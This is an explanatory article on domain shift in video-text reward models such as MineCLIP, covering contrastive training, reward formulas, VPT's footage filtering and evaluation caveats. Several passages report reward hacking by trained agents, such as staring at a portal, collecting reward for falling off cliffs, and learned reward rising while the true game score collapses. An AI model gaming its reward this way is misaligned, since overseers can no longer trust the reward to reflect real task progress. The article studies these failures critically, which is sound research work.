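# Domain shift between human-recorded video and agent observations in video-text reward models

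## How a video-text model scores an agent, and where human footage and agent observations differ

A video-text reward model is a neural network that takes a short video clip and a written task, such as "shear a sheep", and returns a number for how well the two match. Researchers use that number as the reward when they train an agent, a program that acts in a game, in a simulator or through a robot's body. They do this mostly to avoid writing rewards by hand, which requires someone to decide what counts as progress on every task and find a way to measure it. The model can instead learn from the years of online video in which people do things and talk about what they are doing. The standard example is MineCLIP, introduced in *MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) and trained on narrated YouTube videos of the game Minecraft.

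The model learns from human footage, which is video recorded by or of people, but it then scores agent observations, which are the frames an agent sees while acting. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is applied to is called domain shift. If the difference is large enough, the model can give wrong scores to the clips the agent needs scored.

A wrong score matters so much in reinforcement learning because the reward is the training algorithm's only information about the task. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward. It chooses actions using a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network. The training algorithm lets the policy act for a while, records the runs (called rollouts), and adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. If standing still earns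 a high reward, a good algorithm therefore produces an agent that stands still.

A simulator could often compute the reward from its own internal state, for instance by checking whether the agent's inventory contains wool. A video-text reward model has no access to that state. It gets the sentence describing the task and the most recent frames (sixteen for MineCLIP).

### How the model learns to match clips and sentences

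The usual design has two encoders, one for video and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that defines an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The encoders share this space and scale every arrow to length 1. To compare a clip with a sentence, the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Because the arrows have length 1, this sum, called the inner product, equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

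Contrastive training makes the angles meaningful. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP, the model that set the pattern, on 400 million images and their captions. For each batch, the program embeds N images and their N captions and fills an N × N table with the cosine of every possible pairing. The training step then changes both encoders to raise the cosines of the N real pairs and lower those of the N² − N wrong pairs. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image was compared with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The procedure is the same for video, with clips in place of images and narration in place of captions.

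The loss, the quantity that training drives down, goes by the name InfoNCE and comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. In the form with cosines, which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) writes out, the loss for a clip with embedding v, its true sentence t₀ and K wrong sentences t₁ to t_K is

L = −log [ exp(v·t₀/τ) / ( exp(v·t₀/τ) + exp(v·t₁/τ) + … + exp(v·t_K/τ) ) ]

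averaged over all clips. The fraction inside the brackets is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It is the probability the model gives to the true sentence, and the loss approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. CLIP averages this loss with its mirror image, in which each caption has to pick out its image.

The temperature τ sets how sharply the softmax reacts to small differences between cosines. Radford and colleagues learned τ during training but capped 1/τ, the factor that multiplies the cosines, at 100. In practice, training reaches that cap. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) reports a learned temperature of exactly 0.01, equivalent to a factor of 100, for every CLIP model in the study.

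The loss depends only on the differences between cosines, so adding 0.1 to every entry in the table does not change it. Training teaches the model only to score the right sentence above the others. A cosine of 0.28 therefore has no meaning by itself, and does not indicate that a task is 28 per cent finished.

Van den Oord and colleagues also derived the score that a perfectly trained model would give. For clips and sentences, the exponentiated score is proportional to p(clip | sentence) / p(clip), which measures how much more common a clip is alongside that sentence than in general. Both probabilities refer to the training data. For a kind of clip that people never record, both are close to zero, and the data contain almost nothing to determine their ratio. The network still returns a score for such a clip, but training has done little to make it accurate.

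### From similarity to reward

The simplest reward is the cosine between the task sentence and what the agent currently sees. *MARVL* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, describes this as a common choice under the name CLIP score. Since the training only ever settled which sentence beats which, though, there is a case for rewarding exactly that, and Fan and colleagues did so. They compare the clip with the task sentence and also with several negative prompts, other task sentences that compete with the intended one. For "shear a sheep" the negative prompts may include "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". The reward is

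r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

where N is the number of prompts, including the intended one, and P is the softmax probability of the intended one. The term 1/N is the probability that a blind guess would give it. Subtracting it and cutting off at zero means that the agent earns nothing for clips that the model matches no better than chance.

Suppose the agent is shearing a sheep and the four prompts have cosines of 0.28, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.25 (these numbers are invented but plausible). Now suppose that something about the look of the footage, unrelated to what the agent is doing, raises the second cosine to 0.29.

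| Prompt | Cosine before | Probability before | Cosine after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shear a sheep (the task) | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| hunt a sheep | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| milk a cow | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| hunt a cow | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Multiplied by 100, the first set of scores is 28, 26, 25 and 25. The probability of the task sentence is 1 / (1 + e⁻² + 2e⁻³) = 0.81, and the reward is 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56. If the second score is 29 instead, the probability falls to 1 / (1 + e + 2e⁻³) = 0.26 and the reward to 0.01, even though the agent did the same thing.

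The cosine of the task sentence did not change, so a plain cosine reward would have stayed the same. Conversely, if the change in look had raised all four cosines by 0.03, the softmax reward would have stayed at 0.56, while the plain cosine would have risen from 0.28 to 0.31 with no change in the agent's behavior. Whether a shift does harm therefore depends on both the shift and the reward formula.

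### Which shifts change the reward

Let v be the embedding a clip would have if it looked like the training footage, and v + δ its embedding in the agent's rendering. The score for a prompt with embedding t then changes from v·t to (v + δ)·t, a difference of δ·t. A displacement perpendicular to every prompt embedding in use has no effect on the scores, however long it is, but even a short one towards a competing prompt can undo the reward. In the example, δ·t was 0.03 for "hunt a sheep" and zero for the other prompts. Since t has length 1, δ must have a length of at least 0.03, which requires the embedding to turn by about 1.7 degrees. It would have to turn further to leave the other three cosines unchanged, because sentences about sheep and cows have similar embeddings.

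If δ is the same for every frame or clip, each prompt's cosine rises or falls by a fixed amount across the whole rollout. This is an idealisation, because the encoder is not linear and the same pixel change, such as a logo in the corner, need not move every embedding by the same amount. Under this assumption, if clip A matched "shear a sheep" better than clip B did before the shift, it still does, so the reward for an agent trained on the plain cosine ranks behaviours in the same order as before.

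The softmax reward has no such protection. A constant shift δ multiplies the odds between prompts i and j by exp(100 δ·(tᵢ − tⱼ)), which in the example is a factor of about 20 in favour of hunting. Clips still keep their order when there are only two prompts, but they may not with three or more, because the shift can lower the reward far more for a clip whose closest competing prompt is "hunt a sheep" than for one whose closest competing prompt is "milk a cow". If the shift pushes P below 1/N for a whole range of clips, the cut-off also gives near misses and hopeless attempts the same reward of zero, so the agent cannot learn from the difference between them.

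The problem is worse when δ varies with behaviour. Suppose that, without δ, a clip of the agent shearing the sheep has a cosine of 0.28 and a clip of it running around the sheep has 0.26. If running around makes the picture swing in a way that happens to add 0.03, the second clip scores 0.29 and outscores the first. Any reward built on that cosine, plain or softmax, can then favour the wrong behaviour, and no fixed correction will repair it.

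This algebra shows which displacements would matter, but only experiments can establish their size and direction for a real model.

### Five differences between the two kinds of video

Minecraft supplies concrete cases of the ways in which footage and observations come apart.

Human players turn the camera with a mouse, and their recorded gameplay is mostly smooth. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the agent's view jumped in increments of 15 degrees, up to 60 degrees in one step.

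Human-recorded video can contain overlays, which are anything drawn over the scene. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), a project that taught an agent to play Minecraft from online videos, had to filter out overlays that don't appear on an agent's screen, including channel logos, subscribe buttons and a small picture of the narrator.

Minecraft's default brightness is 0, which the game labels "gloomy". The VPT team set brightness to 2 in the agent's environment because many online videos use that value. An agent running on the default would see a darker world than those videos show.

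*Skill.* People who publish gameplay videos can usually play, but an agent at the start of training cannot, so it gets into situations that competent players leave at once or never enter. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has not yet learned to mine a block and keeps choosing the wrong action, while the model that plans its next moves as video keeps proposing the same step. The system uses video to plan and has no video-text reward, but it faces the same gap, because its planner has to stay on task when the agent's failures lead to situations that the expert videos don't show.

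*Action distribution.* An agent that can take the same actions as people may take them in different proportions. In the VPT recordings, human players pressed nothing and did not move the mouse in 35 per cent of time steps. An early agent trained to imitate them did nothing in a far larger share, often more than 95 per cent. The available actions can also differ. In the MineDojo simulator, an agent can craft an item with a single command, so it never has to open the inventory screen that fills the picture when a person crafts.

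Overlays and display settings change how a state looks, so the same sheep, shears and player position produce different pixels. Skill and action distribution change which states occur, so an agent's frame may show something no video contains, even if it is drawn exactly as it would appear on YouTube. In single frames, camera behaviour belongs with overlays and display settings, since a person could have seen each frame. Over a whole clip, it also produces sequences that no person would record, which matters because a video-text model scores clips.

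When human footage and agent observations differ only in appearance, every agent clip has a human counterpart, so one can try to make the two alike by filtering the footage or changing the agent's renderer. When the states themselves differ, there is no counterpart to match, so someone has to collect or construct new examples. Recent papers on reward models for robots report both problems. According to *Beyond Pixels* (2026), models trained on large robot datasets tend to mis-score scenes that mean the same but look different. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which CLIP, used as a reward without further training, had difficulty with shifts in how actions are specified and how the environment behaves.

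### Why training the agent makes errors worse

A classifier that is wrong on one clip in a thousand may be useless as a reward, even though it is good enough for most purposes. The agent's clips are not a random sample, because the training algorithm changes the policy in whatever direction raises the score. A false positive reward, which is a high score for behaviour that does not perform the task, raises the score as well as performing the task does, and is often easier to reach.

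Low error on the training footage does not by itself guarantee low regret, which is the shortfall in true reward against the best possible policy. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a learned reward equals the true one everywhere except on a set B of clips, where the learned reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. If B makes up a share ε of the training footage, the average error on that footage is ε, which can be arbitrarily small. Suppose also that the agent can get into B and stay there. A policy that does so collects the maximum learned reward at every step, so no policy scores higher on the learned reward, but it earns no true reward. Its regret is as large as possible if some other policy earns full true reward throughout.

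It would help if the footage covered the kinds of clips the policy produces. If the policy visits no kind of clip more than C times as often as the footage contains it, the average error on the policy's clips is at most C times the average error on the footage. With an error of 0.001 and a C of 5, the bound is 0.005, which is little to worry about. With a C of 1,000, the bound is 1 and no longer excludes anything. Domain shift makes C large. For example, a beginning agent produces many clips of itself bumping against a wall for half a minute, which are very rare in footage of competent players.

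The gap between human footage and agent observations also changes during training. Part of it exists before training starts, since the agent's frames already differ from YouTube's. The rest arises because the policy keeps changing while the reward model stays fixed, which also happens with language models. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimisation, in which a policy raises its learned reward at the expense of real quality, as this kind of distribution shift. The reward model is trained on one policy's outputs but has to score those of a policy that drifts further from the original with every update. Retraining the reward model along the way, with more weight on the examples most relevant to the current policy, gave clearly better results in summarisation and chatbot tasks. A video-text model that stays frozen throughout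 the agent's training does not get this correction.

The effect has occurred in experiments that used no human footage. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, describes an early case from Atari games. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The model's reward rose during training while the actual game score collapsed.

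*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) found much the same problem with a current vision-language model, which was given video of a simulated robot arm and asked whether the arm had succeeded, yes or no. In a task called Assemble-Nut, the model often reported success while the arm was still picking up the nut. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose but the agent never completed the task. This model answers in words instead of comparing embeddings, so the problem is not limited to rewards based on cosine similarity.

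The failure is also hard to see during training, because the reward curve looks excellent. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that over-optimisation is hard to detect without labelled validation data from the regions the policy is exploring. Held-out YouTube clips don't come from those regions.

### A precise reward model that misled its agents

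Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, came close to testing that last point directly. They adapted CLIP to three game environments by training it on clips of skilled play paired with written instructions, then used the cosine similarity between clip and instruction as an extra reward. For Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, they had 80,000 such pairs, all recorded from well-trained agents. The reward model's training clips and the new agents' observations therefore came from the same game, with no webcam pictures or unfamiliar settings, and differed mainly in which states occurred.

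On held-out clips from Crafter, the better of two reward models reached a precision of 0.98, meaning that about 2 per cent of the clips it would have rewarded were false positives. Yet an agent trained with this model scored 10.8 on a scale that combines success rates over many sub-tasks, compared with 16.8 for an agent with no extra reward and 19.7 for one with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Huang and colleagues attribute the low score to false positives on the unfamiliar states that agents reach during training.

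That explanation is plausible, but the Crafter result is weaker support for it than it appears. Huang and colleagues report that the fixed list of instructions, which led towards mining a diamond, hindered the agents in a game where they had to react to events. The list didn't cover what to do when zombies attack, for example. Some of the drop may therefore come from the instructions rather than the scores. The reported precision of 0.98 is also inconsistent with the paper's other figures for the same model, a recall of 0.97 and an F1 score of 0.85. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it should be about 0.98. At least one of the three numbers must be mislabelled. In Minigrid, a world of simple coloured shapes, the same type of reward model had a precision of only 0.73, and the agent's score also fell, from 24.9 without the extra reward to 19.4 with it.

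Some of the false positives had little to do with unfamiliar states. When the researchers played a clip backwards or put "do not" in front of the instruction, the cosine similarity stayed high, even though they had trained the model with similar altered pairs as wrong answers. The similarity measure was poor at distinguishing the altered pairs from the originals. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agents collected reward for falling off cliffs.

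The cleanest evidence in the paper comes from a version of Montezuma's Revenge in which Huang and colleagues did not use the vision model. They read the agent's position directly from the game and built artificial rewards with known faults. An agent with only a bonus for unfamiliar states learned to leave the starting area in every run. Adding a perfect reward for each instruction made it learn somewhat faster. When the agent also received a small reward for just coming near each target, the success rate dropped to 73 per cent. When it was rewarded for following instructions in any order, the rate was 17 per cent, far worse than with no instruction reward. Those agents kept trying to follow the last instruction on the list, "walk left to the door", without first getting the key that opens it.

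## MineCLIP: a reward model trained on YouTube and used without adaptation

MineCLIP came out of MineDojo, a project that combined a Minecraft simulator with a large collection of Minecraft videos and texts from the web. Fan and colleagues gathered more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, with a total of 33 years of footage and 2.2 billion words of transcript. They excluded videos that had fewer than 100 views, were shorter than a minute, were in portrait format, were age-restricted, or had a title or description flagged by a toxicity detector. None of these filters checked what appeared on screen, so nothing removed webcam pictures, channel logos or unusual display settings.

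### How the training worked

To turn the videos into training pairs, Fan and colleagues listed Minecraft's creatures, blocks and items and searched the transcripts for these words. They extended each match to a passage of 16 to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), picked a random moment within it, and cut out 8 to 16 seconds of video around that moment. This gave them 640,000 pairs. Nobody checked that the player was doing what the narration mentioned, so a passage about cows could be paired with video of someone digging a tunnel. The official code page, MineDojo's *MineCLIP*, offers a larger list of clips from which they drew the 640,000, so other researchers can approximate the training set but not copy it exactly.

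The training program takes 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip, at 160 × 256 pixels. MineCLIP starts from the published weights of CLIP, whose image encoder turns each frame into an embedding of 512 numbers. An aggregator combines the 16 embeddings into one clip embedding. Fan and colleagues built two versions of it. The average version takes the mean of the embeddings, so the order of the frames makes no difference. The attention version uses a small transformer, a neural network whose output can depend on their order. Training made two passes through the data and adjusted the transformer, two small layers after the aggregator, and the last two layers of CLIP's image and text encoders.

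The only augmentation was a random crop. Augmentation alters training examples at random so that the model learns to ignore the alteration. The program cuts the same random rectangle from all 16 frames of a clip and scales it to full size. Some crops will remove a logo in the corner, which may make the model slightly less dependent on it. But cropping doesn't prepare the model for a darker screen, and because the rectangle stays fixed throughout the clip, it doesn't imitate abrupt camera movements either.

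### Results against other rewards

MineCLIP stays frozen while the agent trains and scores the latest 16 frames at each step. Fan and colleagues trained the policy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They state that MineCLIP gives a high-quality reward "without any domain adaptation techniques", despite the gap between noisy YouTube videos and clean simulator frames. Such techniques could include extra training on simulator frames.

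The main evidence on MineCLIP comes from 12 tasks, and the simulator can check success on eight of them. On those eight, the experiments compared MineCLIP with a hand-written reward that used information hidden from MineCLIP, such as the distance to the nearest cow. Other agents learned from a reward for success alone, known as a sparse reward, or from ordinary CLIP's scores. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs with 200 test episodes each.

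| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, average | Hand-written reward | Sparse reward | Ordinary CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 48.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.6 | 52.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.0 | 41.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 60.1 | 87.5 | 47.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 72.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
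| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The mean across the eight tasks is 37 per cent for the attention version, 45 for the hand-written reward and 7 for the sparse reward. Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP competitive with the hand-written reward because a paired t-test found no significant difference (p = 0.40). The test had little chance of detecting one with only eight tasks and such scattered results. A 95 per cent confidence interval computed from the same eight pairs puts the attention version between 27 points worse and 12 points better than the hand-written reward. The rates for individual tasks are also uncertain. For milking a cow, the standard deviation across the three runs is 37 points.

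The comparison with the sparse reward is more informative because, on these eight tasks, the MineCLIP agents received the simulator's success signal as well as the MineCLIP score. Adding the score raised the success rate for hunting a cow from 0.3 to 83.5 per cent. A score with no useful information about the agent's frames is very unlikely to have produced that increase, so MineCLIP's training on YouTube carried over to the simulator, at least for cows.

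The table doesn't show how these agents would have performed with MineCLIP's score alone. The success signal rewards an agent for finishing the task even if some other behaviour also scores well. It was also used in self-imitation, in which the policy learns to repeat its own best past runs. A run was stored if the simulator counted it as a success, or if its total reward was far enough above the average of the runs already stored. Successful runs were then the most likely to be used as examples. Fan and colleagues found that self-imitation greatly improved performance and stability. All the methods in the table used self-imitation, so it doesn't favour MineCLIP over the hand-written reward, but it did let the true outcome correct the learned score.

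A later experiment in the same paper suggests how much such selection can affect performance. Fan and colleagues trained a single agent for all 12 tasks to imitate successful runs from the earlier training. Compared with the original agent, its success rate rose from 12.1 to 73.5 per cent at shearing sheep but fell from 83.5 to 46.8 per cent at hunting cows. The earlier runs therefore contained enough good sheep-shearing to learn from, so the original agent's poor result need not mean that MineCLIP cannot recognise the task.

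The agent's existing skill also mattered. When Fan and colleagues trained the 12-task agent on a new task, hunting a pig, with the MineCLIP reward, its success rate rose from 1.3 per cent to 46.0 per cent. An agent trained from scratch with the same reward and the same amount of practice succeeded in 0.0 per cent of episodes. Both had only about 5 per cent of the usual amount of practice, so the agent that started from scratch may have needed longer. Still, the result fits the idea that a reward learned from competent players' videos is more useful to an agent that already gets into the situations those videos show.

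Agents trained on ordinary CLIP never succeeded at any of the eight tasks. Fan and colleagues suspect that Minecraft's creatures look so different from real ones that CLIP's scores were worse than no guidance. That comparison implies that the CLIP agents also received the success signal. If they did, the spider task supports the claim, because the success signal alone produced a 47.8 per cent success rate and adding CLIP's scores reduced it to zero. Training on YouTube clips evidently removed much of the shift from ordinary photographs to a video game, which is much larger than the shift from YouTube to the simulator.

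The paper also tests how well the policy, but not the reward model, copes with changed visuals. The agent uses MineCLIP's frozen image encoder to process its own view. In 27 scenarios with unfamiliar weather, lighting and terrain, its success rate at hunting a cow fell from 83.5 to 55.9 per cent, while that of an agent with CLIP's original encoder fell from 72.7 to 16.7 per cent. The second agent had been trained by imitation instead of reinforcement learning, so the encoder was not the only difference. Neither agent was learning during the test, so the result does not show whether MineCLIP's scores would have stayed accurate in the new scenery.

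### The jerky camera

An appendix qualifies the claim that no adaptation was necessary. During training, Fan and colleagues saw the agent switch rapidly between movements and camera turns, because PPO picks actions at random from the policy's probabilities. They explain that some tasks require repeating an action several times in a row, such as attacking, which an agent that keeps switching rarely manages. The switching also produces jerky, disorienting video unlike the smooth human gameplay in MineCLIP's training data, and they write that the quality of the reward "deteriorates significantly" as a result.

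The available actions made large jumps in the camera view easy. *Action Space*, in the MineDojo simulator's documentation, lists camera turns of up to 180 degrees in either direction in a single step. Fan and colleagues cut this to 60 degrees, in increments of 15, which leaves nine sideways settings and nine vertical ones that combine into 81 camera actions. Six movements, "use" and "attack" bring the total to 89. The agent picks one action at each step, so it can't turn and walk at once, as people routinely do. If it picks a camera action at random, it turns sideways by 33 degrees on average.

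Their remedy was to add an action-smoothing loss to the quantity that training minimises. Let π_t be the policy's probabilities for the 89 actions at step t. With the window of three steps that they used, the loss is

L = ⅓ [ KL(π_t ‖ π_{t−2}) + KL(π_t ‖ π_{t−1}) ]

Here KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all actions a of p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)). It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The penalty is high for a policy that strongly favours turning left at one step and attacking at the next, and zero for one that favours attacking at all three steps.

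The smoothing loss applies to the policy's action probabilities, not to the actions the agent takes. A policy that gives all 89 actions the same probability at every step has a smoothing loss of zero, even though its camera swings wildly. The loss can only steady the camera once the policy has begun to prefer some actions over others, so it has little effect early in training, when the jitter comes mostly from random choice.

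The weight of the smoothing loss is also puzzling. Fan and colleagues list it as 10⁻⁷, while their entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, has a weight of at least 0.005. If both divergences in the formula equal 3, a drastic change from one step to the next, the smoothing loss is 2 and contributes 0.0000002. An entropy of 3, well below the maximum of 4.5 for 89 actions, contributes 0.015, which is 75,000 times as much. The smoothing loss would matter if the program summed it over the 100,000 steps in its buffer while averaging the other terms, but the paper doesn't mention this.

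The paper doesn't report an experiment with smoothing switched off, so it doesn't establish whether smoothing helped. Its ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one component, cover the reward formula, self-imitation and the two aggregators. It also doesn't compare MineCLIP's scores for smooth and jerky clips of the same behaviour. The claim that jerky motion spoiled the reward therefore rests on observations by people who watched the agents train, rather than on a measurement. Even a clear benefit from smoothing wouldn't show that it had fixed the reward, because steadier actions also make exploration easier. Other researchers can't simply rerun the training without smoothing, because MineDojo's code page lists the model, its weights and the hand-written rewards but no program for the reinforcement learning.

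Fan and colleagues did not adapt MineCLIP to the simulator, but they tried to adapt the agent so that its video would look more like the YouTube footage the model was trained on.

### Sixteen frames in 16 seconds, or in less than one

A second difference in motion, which the paper does not discuss, is the time between frames. MineCLIP learned from 16-frame clips spanning 8 to 16 seconds, so neighbouring frames were about half a second to a second apart. The agent's 16 frames come from consecutive simulator steps, so the time between them depends on how far the game advances at each step.

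Each MineDojo step seems to advance the game by a twentieth of a second. MineDojo builds on an older simulator, *MineRL*, which advances the game by that much after every action, according to *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020). In MineDojo's source code, each step passes one action to the game and returns one picture, with no setting for skipping frames. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023) counts 1,200 MineDojo steps as one minute, which is the same rate.

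Researchers can slow an agent down by making it repeat each action. An earlier Minecraft agent, in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), held most actions, though not camera turns, for four steps, so it could make a new choice every 200 milliseconds, close to a typical human reaction time of 250 milliseconds. Fan and colleagues list no action repetition in their settings. Unless their training program did it anyway, the agent's window covers 0.8 seconds, and its frames are 10 to 20 times closer together than those in the training clips.

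MineCLIP's training clips last 8 to 16 seconds, long enough for a player to spot a cow, walk up to it and milk it. The agent's 16-frame clip covers 0.8 seconds and can show only a fragment of this, which MineCLIP compares with a sentence about the whole sequence. If the agent stands still or walks steadily, the 16 frames will be almost identical, which is unusual in the training clips.

The spacing also complicates the explanation for the camera trouble. The YouTube videos were smooth to watch, but MineCLIP was trained on frames taken half a second to a second apart. If a player turns steadily at 60 degrees per second, neighbouring frames in the training clips differ by 30 to 60 degrees. An agent that turns 30 to 60 degrees in a single step produces the same difference, even though at 20 steps a second it is spinning at up to 1,200 degrees per second. A single large jump should therefore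 resemble the training data, but sixteen jumps in random directions probably don't, because the cow keeps leaving the picture and coming back. Smoothing the camera movement would prevent this, but it would also push the agent towards nearly identical frames, which were rare in the training data too.

The average version of MineCLIP ignores the order of frames, so one might expect it to do better if order and timing were the main problem. It did better at fighting zombies but much worse on all four animal tasks. This doesn't rule out timing, because the average version also loses any useful information in the order.

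Later work has kept the short window. Malato and colleagues score 16 consecutive frames. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) does the same and sets the reward to zero until the agent has collected 16 frames. *Self-supervised Hierarchical Visual Reasoning with World Model* (2026) uses segments of 16 steps and computes a new score every eight frames.

### Three reward formulas and an agent that stared

MineCLIP's success also depended on how the program turned its output into a reward. Fan and colleagues call the formula described earlier DIRECT. It subtracts the probability of a blind guess and sets negative results to zero. *FOUNDER* (2025) later adopted it for a Minecraft baseline. DIRECT-Naive leaves out both operations and uses P, the probability of the task sentence, as the reward at every step. DELTA uses the change in P since the previous step. On the animal tasks, the success rates in per cent were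 as follows.

| Task | DIRECT | DIRECT-Naive | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The same model on the same kind of frames can thus produce an agent that hunts cows in five episodes out of six or one that never does. Fan and colleagues introduced the cut-off because they consider probabilities below chance too uncertain to use. The way episodes end may also explain the difference. In the sheep-hunting task, at least, an episode ends once the agent has killed any animal. With four prompts, DIRECT-Naive gives a reward of about 0.25 per step for clips that match no prompt in particular, and a kill ends this reward. Training discounts rewards by 1 per cent for each step of delay, so 0.25 per step without end is worth 25 in total. DIRECT gives no reward for such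 clips, so the agent loses less by ending the episode. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

DIRECT had its own weakness with things that don't move. When the task was to find a nether portal, a gateway to another region of the game, rewarding the raw probability could train an agent to stare at the portal without going closer. Suppose P is 0.7 when the portal is visible in the distance and 0.9 when the agent is standing in front of it, again with four prompts. DIRECT gives a reward of 0.45 per step for looking from afar, which adds up to 45 over 100 steps. Walking up to the portal would raise the reward to 0.65 per step, but the agent first has to discover this, and it loses reward whenever the portal slips out of view on the way.

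Under DELTA, staring gets no reward, and the walk gets 0.2. Over a whole episode, the rewards add up to the final P minus the initial P, because the intermediate values cancel. Fan and colleagues therefore used DELTA for the portal and three other tasks. They report that it worked better for static objects, but they give figures for the three formulas only for the animal tasks, where DELTA did about as badly as DIRECT-Naive.

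Domain shift may not be why the agent stares at the portal. A clip with a portal in view reasonably matches a sentence about finding one, whether the frames come from YouTube or the simulator. The training pairs probably strengthened this tendency, since Fan and colleagues found them by searching for the names of things rather than actions. MineCLIP can correctly identify a portal in the frame while the reward built on it is still wrong for the task. Making the agent's frames look exactly like the YouTube footage would not have brought this agent any closer to the portal.

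### When MineCLIP judges its own agents

The simulator had no success check for the portal task or for three others, which were to find an ocean, dig a hole and lay a carpet. MineCLIP was the only source of reward on these four tasks. Fan and colleagues also used its attention version to decide which episodes had succeeded, so the results are not independent evidence of what MineCLIP achieves without the true success signal.

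By that measure, agents trained on the attention version succeeded in 37.4 per cent of episodes at finding a portal, 33.4 at finding an ocean, 91.6 at digging a hole and 97.6 at laying a carpet. On the same tasks, those trained on the average version reached 89.8, 54.3, 88.1 and 98.8 per cent, and those trained on ordinary CLIP reached 26.3, 9.9, 0.0 and 0.0. If an agent learns a behaviour that MineCLIP wrongly scores highly, the test will also count that behaviour as a success. In the portal task, for example, the agent is supposed to walk through the portal, but the judge uses the average MineCLIP score over the episode, and staring at the portal for a long time can raise that average.

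To check how well MineCLIP identifies successful runs, Fan and colleagues asked people to assemble 100 successful and 100 failed runs for each of the four tasks. They computed MineCLIP's average score for each run, split the scores into two groups with a clustering algorithm, and set the threshold halfway between the group means. Runs above the threshold counted as successes. Measured against the human labels, these classifications had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, from 97.4 to 100 out of 100.

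These figures are high, but the paper doesn't say who or what produced the 200 runs. If they came from people playing in the simulator, the test includes the change in rendering but not an agent's clumsy movements. If they came from trained agents, the test would be better evidence about the scores during training. Some of the tasks were also easy to judge. Ordinary CLIP, which was useless as a reward for the animal tasks, reached an F1 of 98.4 at recognising when an ocean had been found, probably because real oceans look similar to the game's.

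Fan and colleagues then tested five harder tasks, using 50 YouTube segments for each and a set of negative examples. The attention version's F1 scores were 95.9 for riding a minecart, 91.4 for building a fence, 85.0 for a swimming pool, 78.7 for a farm and 63.7 for a house. If half the examples were successes, labeling every example a success would score 66.7, so the result for houses may be no better than that. The clips were human footage from YouTube, like the training data, so the difference between YouTube and the simulator does not explain the low score for houses.

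Malato and colleagues used MineCLIP to compare five agents that had learned from human demonstrations, and the scores barely differed between agents. Average scores for the ocean search ranged from 19.82 to 20.47, with standard deviations of about 1 for most of the agents. An agent trained with a method called GAIL had the second-highest ocean score, 20.30, even though it never completed any of the four tasks whose outcome the simulator could check and never found a cave in a separate test.

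## Overlays, display settings and player habits: how online footage was matched to the agent's screen

Fan and colleagues adjusted their agent's movements and used the YouTube footage unchanged. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, from the same year, mainly adjusted the footage and the agent's screen. Its appendices contain the best-documented list of how Minecraft videos differ from what an agent sees.

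VPT trains an agent by behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict a player's next action from the frames so far. It is not a reward model and never scores a clip against a sentence. It therefore shows which differences exist between online footage and the agent's screen and how people dealt with them, but not how they affect a reward.

Online videos don't record which keys the player pressed. The VPT team paid contractors to play Minecraft while a program logged their key presses and mouse movements. The team used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers each action from the frames before and after it. This model labelled the online videos with actions, and the agent learned from the labelled videos. The project therefore had to reconcile online footage, contractor recordings and the agent's own frames.

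### Removing unsuitable footage

The team wanted videos of survival mode, in which players start with nothing and gather or craft everything they need. It preferred videos of people playing alone on a computer, with the game's default look. The search terms included "minecraft survival for beginners" and "minecraft gameplay no webcam". The team then rejected videos whose title or description contained any of 15 terms, such as "xbox 360", "pocket edition", "timelapse" and "realistic minecraft", which left about 270,000 hours of video.

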